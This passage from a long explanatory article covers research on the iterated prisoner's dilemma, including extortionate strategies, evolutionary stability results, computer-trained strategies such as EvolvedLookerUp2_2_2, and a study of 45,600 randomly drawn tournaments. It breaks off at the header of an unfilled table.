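Knight and colleagues also looked for extortion in programs that nobody had designed to extort. From each program's moves, they estimated its four probabilities of cooperating against each opponent, then measured how far these were from the nearest extortionate strategy. The highest-scoring programs cooperated with one another but came much closer to extortion against weak opponents. A memory-one strategy can't be selective like this, because its moves depend only on the previous round.

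This is consistent with Press and Dyson's proof that a longer memory gives a player no advantage over an opponent that remembers one round. For any long-memory strategy, some memory-one strategy would produce the same scores against that opponent. But the equivalent strategy can be different for each opponent, and a tournament program has to play all of them with a single rule.

### When high scorers reproduce

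In the usual evolutionary models, strategies reproduce according to their points, and EXTORT-2 earns few points from the matches it wins. Dyson got this backwards in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, when he took the reversal in Stewart and Plotkin's results to mean that the strategy with the best score is the worst for evolution. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out in the same discussion that a successful strategy meets more and more copies of itself, and that two extortioners leave each other with nothing.

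A population made up entirely of EXTORT-2 averages 1 point per round. A single Always Cooperate player in it would average 2.25, so Always Cooperate would spread until EXTORT-2's share fell to 2/7, when both strategies would average about 2.79. A newcomer that always defected would average 3.86 against this mixture, so the mixture could also be invaded.

*The Art of War* summarises Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze's 2013 work as showing that zero-determinant strategies are evolutionarily unstable in general, but can be effective if they can identify their opponents and treat their own kind differently. In the example above, if EXTORT-2 players could recognise and cooperate with each other, they would average 3 points among themselves, and Always Cooperate's 2.25 would no longer be enough to invade.

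Extortion can still help cooperation start. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), note that an extortioner can spread through a population of defectors by chance, since in long matches it earns as much as they do. Once extortioners are common, cooperating earns more than defecting. In large populations, generous strategies then replace the extortioners, according to Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013).

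### Invaders and resisters at different population sizes

How much a strategy benefits from beating its opponent depends on the size of the population. Knight, Harper and colleagues measured this with 164 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018). They used a Moran process, in which the population stays the same size. At each step, every individual plays all the others. One individual, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, then reproduces, and its copy replaces an individual chosen at random. The process stops when only one strategy is left.

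Knight and colleagues ran this for every pair of strategies in populations of 2 to 14, with 1,000 repetitions for each starting mixture. A lone newcomer that scored the same as everyone else would take over a population of N with probability 1/N, so a good invader has to take over with a probability higher than 1/N.

Zero-determinant strategies were not effective at invading or at resisting invasion in populations larger than two. A rough calculation with EXTORT-2 and Tit for Tat shows why two is a special case. With one player of each, only their match against each other counts, and EXTORT-2 takes over slightly more than half the time because it scores 228 to 223. When one EXTORT-2 player faces two Tit for Tat players, the Tit for Tat players also score 600 each in their match against each other. EXTORT-2's chance of taking over then falls to about 22%, below the one in three chance of a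 newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage. In a population of 14, its chance is well below 1%.

The best invaders were strategies that computer searches had trained to maximise their total points. Strong invaders generally did not defect first, but retaliated when others did. This makes sense because a lone invader has to score its points against strategies different from its own.

The best resisters used a handshake, an opening sequence by which copies of a strategy recognise each other. Knight and colleagues had trained three new strategies by rewarding them for taking over populations that started evenly split between the new strategy and another. Two of the three developed handshakes, although nobody had built one in. One of them, TF1, cooperates twice and then defects. If its opponent has made the same three moves, TF1 cooperates until the opponent defects. Only one other strategy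 in the study established cooperation with TF1, after about 20 rounds.

TF1 loses only 2 points in each match against its own copy, since both score 3, 3 and 1 in the three opening rounds. A lone Tit for Tat player in a TF1 population would score about 200 points per match, while the TF1 players would score 598 against each other. But the handshake would make a lone TF1 do just as badly among Tit for Tat players, so it protects TF1 only once TF1 is established.

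Collective Strategy works much like TF1, and it came 182nd of 204 in the round robin described above. A strategy that is among the hardest to displace from a population can therefore score among the lowest against a varied pool of opponents. Each simulation in the population study involved only two strategies and no mutation, so the results do not show how a handshake would fare against newcomers that had evolved to imitate it.

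### Why no strategy is safe for ever

Axelrod's simulation of future tournaments never added a new program, so it couldn't show what happens when newcomers keep arriving. The standard test for that situation is evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it outscores every rare newcomer when almost everyone else uses it. This can happen in two ways:

- it scores more against itself than the newcomer scores against it, or
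- those two scores are equal, and it scores more against the newcomer than the newcomer scores against its own copy.

Tit for Tat fails this test because Always Cooperate ties with it on both counts.

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved a more general result in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987). A pure strategy never chooses at random. If future rounds matter enough, two other strategies can together invade any pure strategy, even when neither could alone. In *No strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994), Lorberbaum extended the result to all strategies, including those that choose at random.

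These proofs assume that players never make errors. Boyd showed in 1989 that some strategies, including Always Defect and a modified Tit for Tat, can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of a mistake. Errors give players occasional reasons to retaliate, so strategies that would otherwise make identical moves get different scores.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, start from a weaker requirement called neutral stability. A strategy is neutrally stable if it does at least as well as any rare newcomer, and infinitely many strategies meet this condition when matches are long enough. But a newcomer that does exactly as well as the residents can still become common by chance, and may then allow a third strategy to invade. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. They report their earlier proof that no strategy,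 however complex, is robust against it if enough rounds are likely. "Win" in their title means keeping hold of a population, not finishing first in a tournament.

Their simplest example begins with a population of Tit for Tat. Always Cooperate makes the same moves as Tit for Tat in this population and earns the same score, so its share can drift up or down. With the usual payoffs and matches of 200 rounds on average, Always Defect can invade once Always Cooperate's share passes about 50%, the same proportion as in the earlier pool of these three strategies.

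A population can move away from defection in a similar way. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with defection, earns the same as Always Defect in a population of defectors. A newcomer that cooperates twice before copying its opponent loses about 2 points against each Always Defect player but gains 397 against each Suspicious Tit for Tat player. The newcomer can invade once Suspicious Tit for Tat makes up just over 0.5% of the population.

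García and van Veelen tested the theory in simulations with strategies of unlimited size. Cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures from an equilibrium in populations of more than 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

This instability doesn't follow from the absence of a dominant strategy. No mixture of newcomers could ever outscore a dominant strategy, but a game without one can still have stable strategies. When drivers choose a side of the road, the best choice depends on what others do, but once everyone drives on the left, a newcomer who drives on the right does worse. A population in the iterated prisoner's dilemma isn't protected in this way, because some newcomers behave exactly as the residents do until a third strategy arrives.

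### Some strategies last much longer than others

Some sequence of mutants can overturn any given equilibrium, and in that sense García and van Veelen are right that none is fundamentally more stable than any other. But the time this takes can vary greatly. In a population of 1,000 Tit for Tat players, a single Always Cooperate mutant has about a 1 in 500 chance of drifting to half the population. In a population of 1,000 defectors, a cooperative strategy can invade once just six players use Suspicious Tit for Tat, and a single mutant has about a 1 in 6 chance of spreading to that number. In both cases, the right invader must also appear while the neutral mutant is still common enough.

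Each of these figures describes only one route, and others may be quicker. Suppose a newcomer defects once, cooperates in the next round, and then exploits only opponents that didn't retaliate. It would profit among Tit for Tat players once Always Cooperate made up about 0.25% of the population. But it would go back to cooperating with Tit for Tat, so its arrival would not by itself end cooperation.

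Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak gave this reply a more general basis in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997). They proved that, under a standard model of evolution, strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share of a population to remain stable. García and van Veelen also accept that the amount of cooperation can vary over time, and they think it depends mainly on which mutants tend to arise and much less on how sophisticated the strategies are.

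## Strategies found by computer search

People wrote most of the strategies described so far, so tournament results partly reflect what those people happened to think of. A computer can search more systematically, either by trying every rule in a small set or, when the set is too large for that, by starting with random rules and repeatedly improving the best. Two studies published in late 2017 took these approaches, and both found strategies that beat Tit for Tat in large pools.

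### Gradual

The first study builds on Gradual, a hand-designed strategy from 1996 that Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu presented in *Our Meeting With Gradual* as an improvement on Tit for Tat. Gradual punishes the opponent's first defection with one defection, the second with two, and the nth with n. After each punishment it cooperates twice, whatever the opponent does. An opponent that makes ten separate defections therefore gets 55 in return, compared with ten from Tit for Tat.

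Gradual's two cooperative moves prevent echo effects. If a Tit for Tat player makes one unprovoked defection, Gradual defects once and then cooperates despite the retaliation that follows, so both players go back to cooperating.

### Trying every rule in a class

Gradual's inventors also wanted a way to compare strategies that did not depend on a hand-picked set of opponents. Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu (1998), in *Complete Classes of Strategies for the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed generating the strategies automatically. A complete class contains every deterministic rule that uses a player's own last X moves and the opponent's last Y moves. Each rule specifies max(X, Y) opening moves and a response to each of the 2^(X+Y) possible recent histories, so the number of rules is

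2^max(X, Y) × 2^(2^(X+Y)).

There are 32 rules that use one move from each player, 1,024 that use one of the player's own moves and two of the opponent's, and 262,144 that use two from each. Mathieu and Delahaye could run at most about 6,000 strategies together, so they worked in stages. They first ranked 30 known strategies, then ran the smaller classes by themselves, turned the winners into new strategies, and tested these in larger and larger pools.

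They ranked strategies mainly by an evolutionary contest like the one in the LessWrong tournament, starting with 100 copies of each strategy and playing 1,000-round matches. Always Defect won the round robin among the 32 smallest rules, but lost the evolutionary contest once the strategies it exploited had died out.

The search produced four new strategies:

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| winner12 | cooperates twice, then plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, except that after defecting it defects again if the opponent has defected twice in a row |
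| tft_spiteful | plays Tit for Tat until the opponent defects twice in a row, then always defects |
| spiteful_cc | cooperates twice, then plays Grim |
| winner21 | defects, cooperates, then plays Tit for Tat, except that after defecting twice in a row it defects again even if the opponent has just cooperated |

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift's main weakness is that it keeps returning to cooperation against Always Defect. The change in winner12 removes this weakness, so winner12 cooperates twice against Always Defect and then defects for the rest of the match. Mathieu and Delahaye derived tft_spiteful and spiteful_cc as simpler relatives of the class winners.

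In a pool of 66 strategies that included all 32 of the smallest rules, winner21 came 16th, but the other three finished in the top four. Mathieu and Delahaye then checked whether these results held under other conditions.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Different match lengths | above 10 rounds, the same ten strategies lead; from 60 rounds, their order stays the same |
| Payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and 0 | almost the same ranking |
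| Each strategy added alone to the class of 1,024 | tft_spiteful comes first, spiteful_cc second and Tit for Tat 13th |
| 5,000 random rules with memories of two to five rounds, run 20 times | winner12, tft_spiteful and spiteful_cc take the top three places, followed by Gradual |
| Invasion of 10,000 copies of Always Defect | each of the ten best strategies takes over if it starts with at least about 75 copies |

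The payoff check is weak because the game, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = 0, fails both standard conditions for an iterated prisoner's dilemma, which require P > S and 2R > T + S. The threshold of 75 copies probably comes from rounding. If the software rounds populations down to whole copies, fewer than 77 copies of winner12 gain less than one copy per generation and never grow in number. Without rounding, about 11 copies would be enough.

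The checks also leave out noise, which would hurt winner12. If a Tit for Tat player accidentally defects once against winner12, the two enter a three-round cycle that earns each only 2 points per round.

Most of the best strategies combine Tit for Tat with Grim. Mathieu and Delahaye take this as a sign that Tit for Tat is not severe enough and that Grim is slightly too severe. But the choice of opponents may have influenced this result. Opponents drawn evenly from all possible rules do not reward cooperation on average, which favours strategies that quickly stop cooperating with them. The evolutionary contest eliminates many such opponents, but only after they have affected the sizes of the other populations. The surviving strategies mostly cooperate with one another and earn equal scores, so their final order depends on how fast their populations grew earlier.

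### Training larger programs

A rule that uses both players' last two moves and the opponent's first two must specify a move for each of 64 situations. There are 2^64 such rules, or about 18 billion billion, even with the opening moves fixed. No computer could try them all, so a search has to concentrate on promising ones. Mathieu and Delahaye wrote that evolutionary algorithms "do not seem to work" for finding robust strategies. About six weeks later, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reported several strategies that did well in large tournaments.

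They trained programs of four main forms:

- A **lookup table** lists a move for each combination of selected past moves. A variant called Gambler lists probabilities of cooperating instead.
- A **finite state machine** is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the opponent's last move determine both its next move and its next state. The largest had 16 states, two of which it never used.
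- A **hidden Markov model** also has states, but it chooses its moves and changes of state at random, with probabilities set by the training.
- A **neural network** combines 17 facts about the match, such as recent moves, the opponent's first two moves and each player's total defections. The best versions needed only five units between input and output.

The evolutionary training worked as follows:

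1. The computer created 40 candidate programs of one form.
2. Each candidate played many matches against every opponent in the training pool, and the computer calculated its average score.
3. The 10 highest-scoring candidates survived.
4. The computer made new candidates by combining parts of survivors and changing parts at random, with a mutation rate of 10%.
5. It repeated the process for 500 generations.

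At these settings the search evaluates at most 20,000 different candidates. Harper and colleagues trained the Gambler programs with a related method called particle swarm optimisation, which moves the probabilities in a group of candidates towards the best values found so far.

The training also rediscovered known strategies. When a table could use only each player's last move, the search produced Grim. With a slightly longer memory, it found winner12 in fewer than ten generations.

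### How the winning table works

EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 cooperates in the first two rounds and then follows its lookup table. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.lookerup* gives all 64 entries. The table below shows 28 of them, where C means cooperation, D means defection, and each pair of moves starts with the earlier one.

| Own last two moves | Opponent's last two moves | Opponent opened C C | Opened C D | Opened D C | Opened D D |
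|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C | C C | C | D | D | C |
| C C | C D | D | C | D | D |
| C C | D C | C | D | D | D |
| C D | C C | D | D | C | D |
| C D | D C | C | D | D | C |
| D C | C D | C | C | C | D |
| D D | C C | D | D | D | D |

Suppose the opponent plays Tit for Tat except for one unprovoked defection in round 10. The opponent's first two moves were cooperative, so the program uses the "C C" column throughout.

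| Round | Opponent | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | defects | cooperates |
| 11 | cooperates | defects |
| 12 | defects | cooperates |
| 13 | cooperates | cooperates |

The program retaliates in round 11 but does not retaliate again when the opponent defects in return in round 12. Both cooperate from round 13. Gradual would make the same moves, although nobody designed the trained program to do so.

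Suppose a different opponent cooperates in round 1, defects in round 2 and then cooperates whatever happens. The program uses the "C D" column, so it cooperates in round 3 and defects in every later round. It scores 991 points in a 200-round match, while Tit for Tat would score 599. Against Always Cooperate, the program cooperates throughout because it has no defection to retaliate against.

The opponent's first two moves therefore affect the whole match. In its 64-entry table, the program cooperates in 10 of the 16 situations for an opponent that opened with two cooperative moves, but in only 4 of 16 if the opponent defected in round 2 or in both rounds. Harper and colleagues found that tables generally did better when they included opening moves.

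Judging an opponent by its opening can also lower the program's score. If an opponent defects in round 2 and plays Tit for Tat from then on, the two never reach steady cooperation, and each averages only 2 points per round.

### The tournaments with 176 strategies

Harper and colleagues entered their programs in a round robin with 176 strategies from the library, 53 of which make some random choices. Each match lasted 200 rounds, but the programs had no information about the length. The organisers ran the tournament 50,000 times without noise and 50,000 times with a 5% chance of reversing each move. In the table, names ending in "Noise 05" belong to programs trained with 5% noise, and a dash means the program finished outside the top 15.

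| Program | Place without noise | Points per round without noise | Place with 5% noise | Points per round with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (lookup table) | 1 | 2.955 | – | – |
| Evolved HMM 5 (hidden Markov model) | 2 | 2.954 | 6 | 2.392 |
| Evolved FSM 16 (finite state machine) | 3 | 2.952 | 10 | 2.375 |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 5 | 2.919 | 3 | 2.515 |
| PSO Gambler Mem1 (memory-one) | 10 | 2.901 | – | – |
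| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (neural network) | 11 | 2.864 | 2 | 2.534 |
| DBS | 12 | 2.857 | 1 | 2.573 |
| winner12 | 13 | 2.849 | – | – |
| OmegaTFT | 15 | 2.841 | 8 | 2.387 |

Without noise, trained programs took the first 11 places. The order of the top three was largely luck, because their average scores differed by only 0.003 points, while each program's score varied by about 0.01 from run to run. Tit for Tat did not win any of the 50,000 runs.

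Winner12's 13th place is good independent evidence for Mathieu and Delahaye's method, because they had selected Winner12 in a different pool. Their other results held up less well. The rule tft_spiteful, which the library calls Spiteful Tit for Tat, finished outside the top 15 without noise but ninth with noise.

Ranking by match wins again gave a very different order. Without noise, Always Defect typically beat 162 of its 175 opponents but did not reach the top 15 by score. None of the 15 highest scorers ranked in the top 15 by match wins. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won about 48 matches per tournament. Unlike Tit for Tat, it can finish ahead of an opponent that defects first, because it sometimes defects several times in return.

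With 5% noise, DBS, the program designed to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones, came first in about 82% of runs, a figure calculated from the average and spread of its ranks. It needed about six times as much computing time as Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05. DBS did not win at 1% noise with its default settings, but one of those settings depends on the expected noise level, so a better-adjusted version might have won.

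EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 performs poorly when there are errors. If one of two copies defects by accident in the middle of a match, both alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until another error occurs, averaging 2 points per round. An error in the opening does more lasting damage. At 5% noise, a cooperative opponent has a 10% chance of defecting by accident in at least one of its first two moves, and the program then uses the wrong column of its lookup table for the rest of the match.

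### What the training favoured

The best trained programs followed much of Axelrod's advice. They did not defect first, they retaliated quickly, and they cooperated fully with other strong programs. They scored more than Tit for Tat mainly because they exploited weaker opponents that had defected against them. Harper and colleagues note that training for points did not produce extortionate strategies, possibly because several training opponents retaliate harshly.

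These results contradict Axelrod's advice against being too clever. A table with 64 entries outscored every simpler program in the tournament, even though an opponent could not easily work out its rule. Axelrod worried that an opponent would stop cooperating with a program it could not understand, but that matters less here because few programs in the pool try to work out the other player's rule.

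However, complexity explains only part of the trained programs' success. PSO Gambler Mem1 remembers one round and consists of four probabilities of cooperating:

| Previous round (program, opponent) | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| both cooperated | 100% |
| cooperated, defected | 52% |
| defected, cooperated | 0% |
| both defected | 12% |

This program outscored every handwritten strategy, including the far more complicated DBS. It beat DBS by 0.044 points per round, and the best program with a longer memory scored another 0.054 higher. So a very simple rule with well-chosen numbers achieved nearly half of the trained programs' advantage over DBS. Like the larger programs, it keeps defecting against an opponent that cooperates after being punished, and it never defects first.

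### How much the training opponents mattered

The comparison's main weakness is that the trained programs had already practised against many of the tournament's opponents. Strategies such as DBS and OmegaTFT were written for other tournaments, and their designers could not adjust them to this pool. The results therefore show that training works well against opponents known in advance, but they are weaker evidence that it works well against unfamiliar ones.

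Success against a few familiar opponents could account for a large part of the lead. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 finished 0.098 points per round ahead of DBS, or about 17 points per round summed across 175 opponents. A program gains 2 points per round by exploiting an opponent instead of cooperating with it, so exploiting nine opponents with which DBS only cooperated would be enough to produce the whole lead.

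Harper and colleagues had trained most of the programs on an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several other strategies. They did not report separate scores against the added strategies. They acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

The 272-strategy tournament in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* partly tests how strategies found by computer search perform against unfamiliar opponents, because it added the original code of Axelrod's 63 programs, most of which were not in the 2017 tournament. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 still came first, but its lead over OmegaTFT was only 0.016 points per round, compared with 0.114 in 2017. OmegaTFT came third, up from 12th in a tournament of the library's strategies without the original programs. Unfamiliar opponents may have narrowed the lead, but Axelrod's pool was also unusually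 favourable to variants of Tit for Tat, such as OmegaTFT.

A better test would score the programs against opponents left out of training. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) does this for programs that language models wrote and improved for adversarial games scored by win rate. Each search method trained against five opponents, and the researchers then tested its best programs against five others. Programs from one method, ShinkaEvolve, won 78% of games against the training opponents but only 34% against the new ones. Another method, FAMOU, had a much smaller gap. These games differ from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the size of the drop may not carry over, but the result shows why high scores against training opponents are not enough to judge a program.

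Recent work on the iterated prisoner's dilemma itself provides weaker tests. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) trained programs for a three-round game against nine fixed opponents and scored them on a separate test group, which the researchers deliberately kept similar to the training group. One training method concentrated on the opponent against which the program did worst. That opponent was Always Defect, so the program got no practice with cooperative players.

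*In Trust We Survive* (2026) describes a program, Emergent Trust Learning, that cannot memorise its opponents in advance because it learns only during each 500-round match and starts afresh with every opponent. It had the highest success rate in the paper's round robin, ahead of Tit for Tat and of strategies designed to exploit its trust. However, its designers chose the opponents, so the result is little evidence of how it would do in other pools.

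*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Nath and Al-amin, 2026) simulates ten fixed strategies, although its title suggests a much larger search. Li, Nath and Al-amin announce a "hybrid genetic and CMA-ES optimization" (CMA-ES is a method that adjusts the direction and size of its random changes as it searches), but they did not run it and list it as future work. Three of the ten strategies remember two rounds, out of 65,536 possible sets of responses to the last two rounds.

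The three strategies with two-round memory made up 61% of the final population in the main simulation, twice their share of the strategies. When the researchers ran the one-round and two-round strategies in separate pools, players cooperated in 80% of moves in both. The extra memory helped these three strategies compete with the others but did not make a population more cooperative.

Li and colleagues also report that each of the three took over from Always Defect in all 50 trials, starting with 10% of the population. They did not give any one-round strategy the same test. With 20 rounds per match and no noise, Tit for Tat outscores Always Defect when 36z > x, where z and x are their respective shares of the population, so it too would have started to spread from any share above 2.7%. Tit for Two Tats was the most common strategy in the final population, at 28%. None of its nine rivals is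 built to exploit its tolerance of isolated defections, as Tester was in Axelrod's second tournament.

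## 45,600 tournaments with randomly drawn entrants and rules

When researchers pick ten strategies and one set of rules, a strategy's success may depend as much on those choices as on the strategy itself. Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper tried to reduce this dependence by drawing both the entrants and the rules at random, thousands of times. Their paper, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, is the study from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that disputes some of Axelrod's advice. In a blog post, *Properties of winning strategies* (2025), Knight explains that Axelrod had generalised from two quite similar tournaments and that the new study was meant to do the opposite.

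### What the computer drew

Each of about 11,400 trials began with a random number from 3 to 195. The computer picked that many entrants from 195 strategies in the Axelrod-Python library, then drew a match length from 1 to 200 rounds, a noise level between 0 and 1 and an ending probability between 0 and 1. The same entrants played four tournaments:

- a standard one, with a fixed match length and no noise
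- a noisy one, with the same match length
- one with random endings and no noise
- one with both noise and random endings.

The payoffs were always 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the ranking went by score, averaged over 10 to 100 repetitions. This makes 45,600 tournaments. (The published files, *A data set of 45686 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments' results* (2023), contain slightly more.)

Tenth place means something different in a pool of 12 than in a pool of 190, so Glynatsi and colleagues compared strategies by normalised rank:

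r = R/(N − 1).

A strategy's normalised rank in a tournament is R/(N − 1), where N is the number of entrants and R is the number of places below first. The winner gets 0, the last entrant gets 1, and third place among 21 gets 2/20, or 0.1. A strategy's overall result is the median of its normalised ranks, so it did at least that well in half of its tournaments.

Gradual, which answers an opponent's nth defection with n of its own, had a better median place than Tit for Tat in three of the four types of tournament. But a median doesn't show how bad the worse half of the results were, and Gradual's results were more spread out, with more very good and very bad places.

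The published analysis includes all the standard tournaments, but it includes noisy and random-ending tournaments only if the noise level and the ending probability were at most 0.1. That leaves 1,150 noisy tournaments, 1,134 with random endings and 117 with both.

### The leaders

The table gives the five best strategies of each type, with their median normalised ranks.

| Type | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
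|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Evolved HMM 5 (0.007) | Evolved FSM 16 (0.010) | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (0.011) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.017) | PSO Gambler 2_2_2 (0.022) |
| Noisy | DBS (0.000) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.008) | Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (0.013) | BackStabber (0.024) | DoubleCrosser (0.025) |
| Random ending | Evolved FSM 16 (0.000) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.013) | MEM2 (0.027) | Evolved HMM 5 (0.043) | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (0.049) |
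| Noise and random ending | Raider (0.022) | MEM2 (0.037) | Prober 3 (0.039) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.048) | Hard Prober (0.072) |

Ten of the top fifteen strategies in standard tournaments came from the computer training that Harper and colleagues published in 2017. BackStabber and DoubleCrosser read the match length from the software and defect in the last two rounds, so they fall out of the top fifteen when the ending is random. Grim, which the library calls Grudger, came tenth with random endings and eighth when noise was added as well. Tit for Tat is not in the top fifteen for any tournament type.

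DBS's median of 0 means that it won at least half of its tournaments, which is remarkable because the pools had 99 entrants on average. It does not show that DBS "won every tournament it participated in", as the paper's caption states. In tournaments with random endings, the strategy with a median of 0 was Evolved FSM 16, the version trained without noise, but the caption attributes a perfect record to Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05.

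### No universal winner, but a strong generalist

Each of the four tournament types has a different leader, so no strategy was the best in all of them. But Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, a machine with 16 internal states that was trained with 5% noise, performed well in all four, although the abstract states that "there is not yet a single strategy that performs well in diverse" scenarios. It is in the top five of every list, and its medians correspond to roughly third, second, second and sixth place in a pool of 100. Glynatsi and colleagues partly acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, where they mention a few strategies with "broadly high performance".

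It performed similarly in other tournaments. It finished in the top five of both 2017 tournaments. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, it came sixth among the library's strategies and seventh of 272 when Axelrod's original programs were included.

Three other strategies made the top fifteen in three of the four types. Two are trained programs, Evolved HMM 5 and Evolved FSM 16. The third is Spiteful Tit for Tat, which Mathieu and Delahaye call tft_spiteful. Its medians were 0.051 with noise, 0.059 with random endings and 0.078 with both, so a simple handwritten rule can also do well under varied conditions.

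Glynatsi and colleagues think that training with noise makes a program a better generalist, as adding noise to training data often does in machine learning. The two 16-state machines support this:

| Median normalised rank | Trained without noise | Trained with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Noisy | 0.078 | 0.008 |
| Random ending | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| Noise and random ending | above 0.115 | 0.048 |

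Training with noise barely hurt the machine's results in tournaments without noise and greatly improved them in noisy ones. But the other two noise-trained programs on the lists, a neural network and a Gambler table, made the top fifteen only in noisy tournaments, while their counterparts trained without noise came seventh and fifth in standard ones. The evidence for the general claim therefore comes mostly from one program.

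### How the range of the draws changes the answer

The study's first preprint version, from 2020, ranked strategies over the full range of noise levels and ending probabilities. The data were the same, but the top-ranked strategies were very different.

| Type | Range of the draws | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | noise from 0 to 1 | Grumpy |
| Noisy | noise below 0.5 | programs that combine the choices of a team of strategies |
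| Noisy | noise up to 0.1 | DBS |
| Random ending | ending probability from 0 to 1 | mostly defecting strategies |
| Random ending | ending probability up to 0.1 | Evolved FSM 16 |
| Noise and random ending | noise below 0.5, ending probability below 0.1 | Always Defect |
| Noise and random ending | both up to 0.1 | Raider |

Across tournaments of all types, the best strategy was Limited Retaliate 3, with a median rank of 0.286, or about 29th place in a pool of 100. No strategy did well across the full range of settings, and a strong generalist appears only when the extreme settings are excluded.

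Grim no longer deters defection once the ending probability reaches 0.5, and Always Defect is dominant at 0.8 or above. A uniform draw from 0 to 1 puts half of the tournaments above 0.5 and a fifth above 0.8.

High noise has a stranger effect. Suppose errors reverse each move with probability e. In a long match against Tit for Tat, a player that tries to cooperate in every round scores more per round than one that tries to defect in every round, by

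(1 − 2e)(2 − 7e).

This is 2 points without noise, the usual difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It falls to zero when e is 2/7, or about 29%, and is negative from there to 50%. Above 50% it is positive again, but only because errors turn most attempts at cooperation into defections. At e = 1, Always Cooperate defects in every round. Tit for Tat tries to retaliate, but its defections come out as cooperation, so Always Cooperate gets 5 points per round.

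Half of the noise levels drawn from 0 to 1 lie in this upside-down region, which may explain why Grumpy did well. Grumpy starts by cooperating and switches to defection only if the opponent's defections outnumber the opponent's cooperative moves by a set margin. At high noise, it would therefore defect by accident for much of a match, while the noise turned its opponents' retaliation into cooperation.

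Limiting noise to 0.1 is sensible, since few people care how a strategy performs when most of its moves are reversed. The limit on the ending probability, however, leaves an unusual set of matches, so the random-ending results are mainly about short matches. An ending probability of 0.1 gives an average of 10 rounds, and half of the remaining tournaments average fewer than about 20. The ending probability in Axelrod's second tournament gives an average of 289 rounds.

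### Which traits went with a good rank

Glynatsi and colleagues also recorded how each strategy behaved and compared this with its normalised rank. Because 0 is the best rank, a negative correlation in the next table means strategies with more of the trait placed higher. The last row gives the distance between a strategy's behaviour and the nearest zero-determinant strategy, which the study uses to gauge extortion.

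| Trait | Standard | Noisy | Random ending | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after mutual cooperation | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.09 |
| Cooperating after the opponent alone defected | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Cooperating after mutual defection | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Share of all moves that are cooperative | −0.32 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| Distance from zero-determinant behaviour | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

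The clearest pattern is that strategies that cooperated after mutual defection ranked lower in every type of tournament. Strategies that cooperated more overall ranked higher in standard tournaments but lower in noisy ones.

These correlations also depend on the range from which the ending probabilities were drawn. With probabilities from 0 to 1, the correlation between rank and overall cooperation was 0.71, compared with −0.06 in the restricted set. The correlation between rank and cooperation after mutual cooperation was 0.41 with the full range and −0.34 in the restricted set, so a trait that looked harmful in the first looked useful in the second. The published paper says that the restriction does not affect the general results, which is hard to reconcile with this change of sign.

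A regression then estimated the effect of each trait with the others held constant. It accounted for 54% of the variation in rank in standard tournaments, 37% in noisy ones, 46% in those with random endings and 54% in those with both noise and random endings. The coefficient for forgiveness, meaning cooperation after a round in which only the opponent defected, was 0.297 in standard tournaments. A strategy that forgave 10 percentage points more often would therefore rank about three places lower in a pool of 100. The drop would be about four places with random endings and less than one place with noise.

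Glynatsi and colleagues misread one of the regression's results. In standard tournaments, the coefficient for a strategy's cooperation rate relative to the pool's average is −0.468, and they take the negative sign to mean that a strategy should cooperate less than average. But a lower normalised rank is better, so the negative sign means that more cooperation goes with a better rank.

### Whether winners match the average

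The study found that strategies perform best when they cooperate about as often as the pool does on average. The winners' cooperation rate divided by the pool's mean clustered around 1 in every tournament type except the one with both noise and random endings, although some winners in tournaments with random endings cooperated much less than the pool.

The range matters here too. The 2020 version had recommended cooperating only 10% as often as the median entrant when endings are random, and 60% as often when there is noise.

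Several large tournaments in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* allow a rough check.

| Tournament | Winner | Winner's cooperation rate | Pool's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
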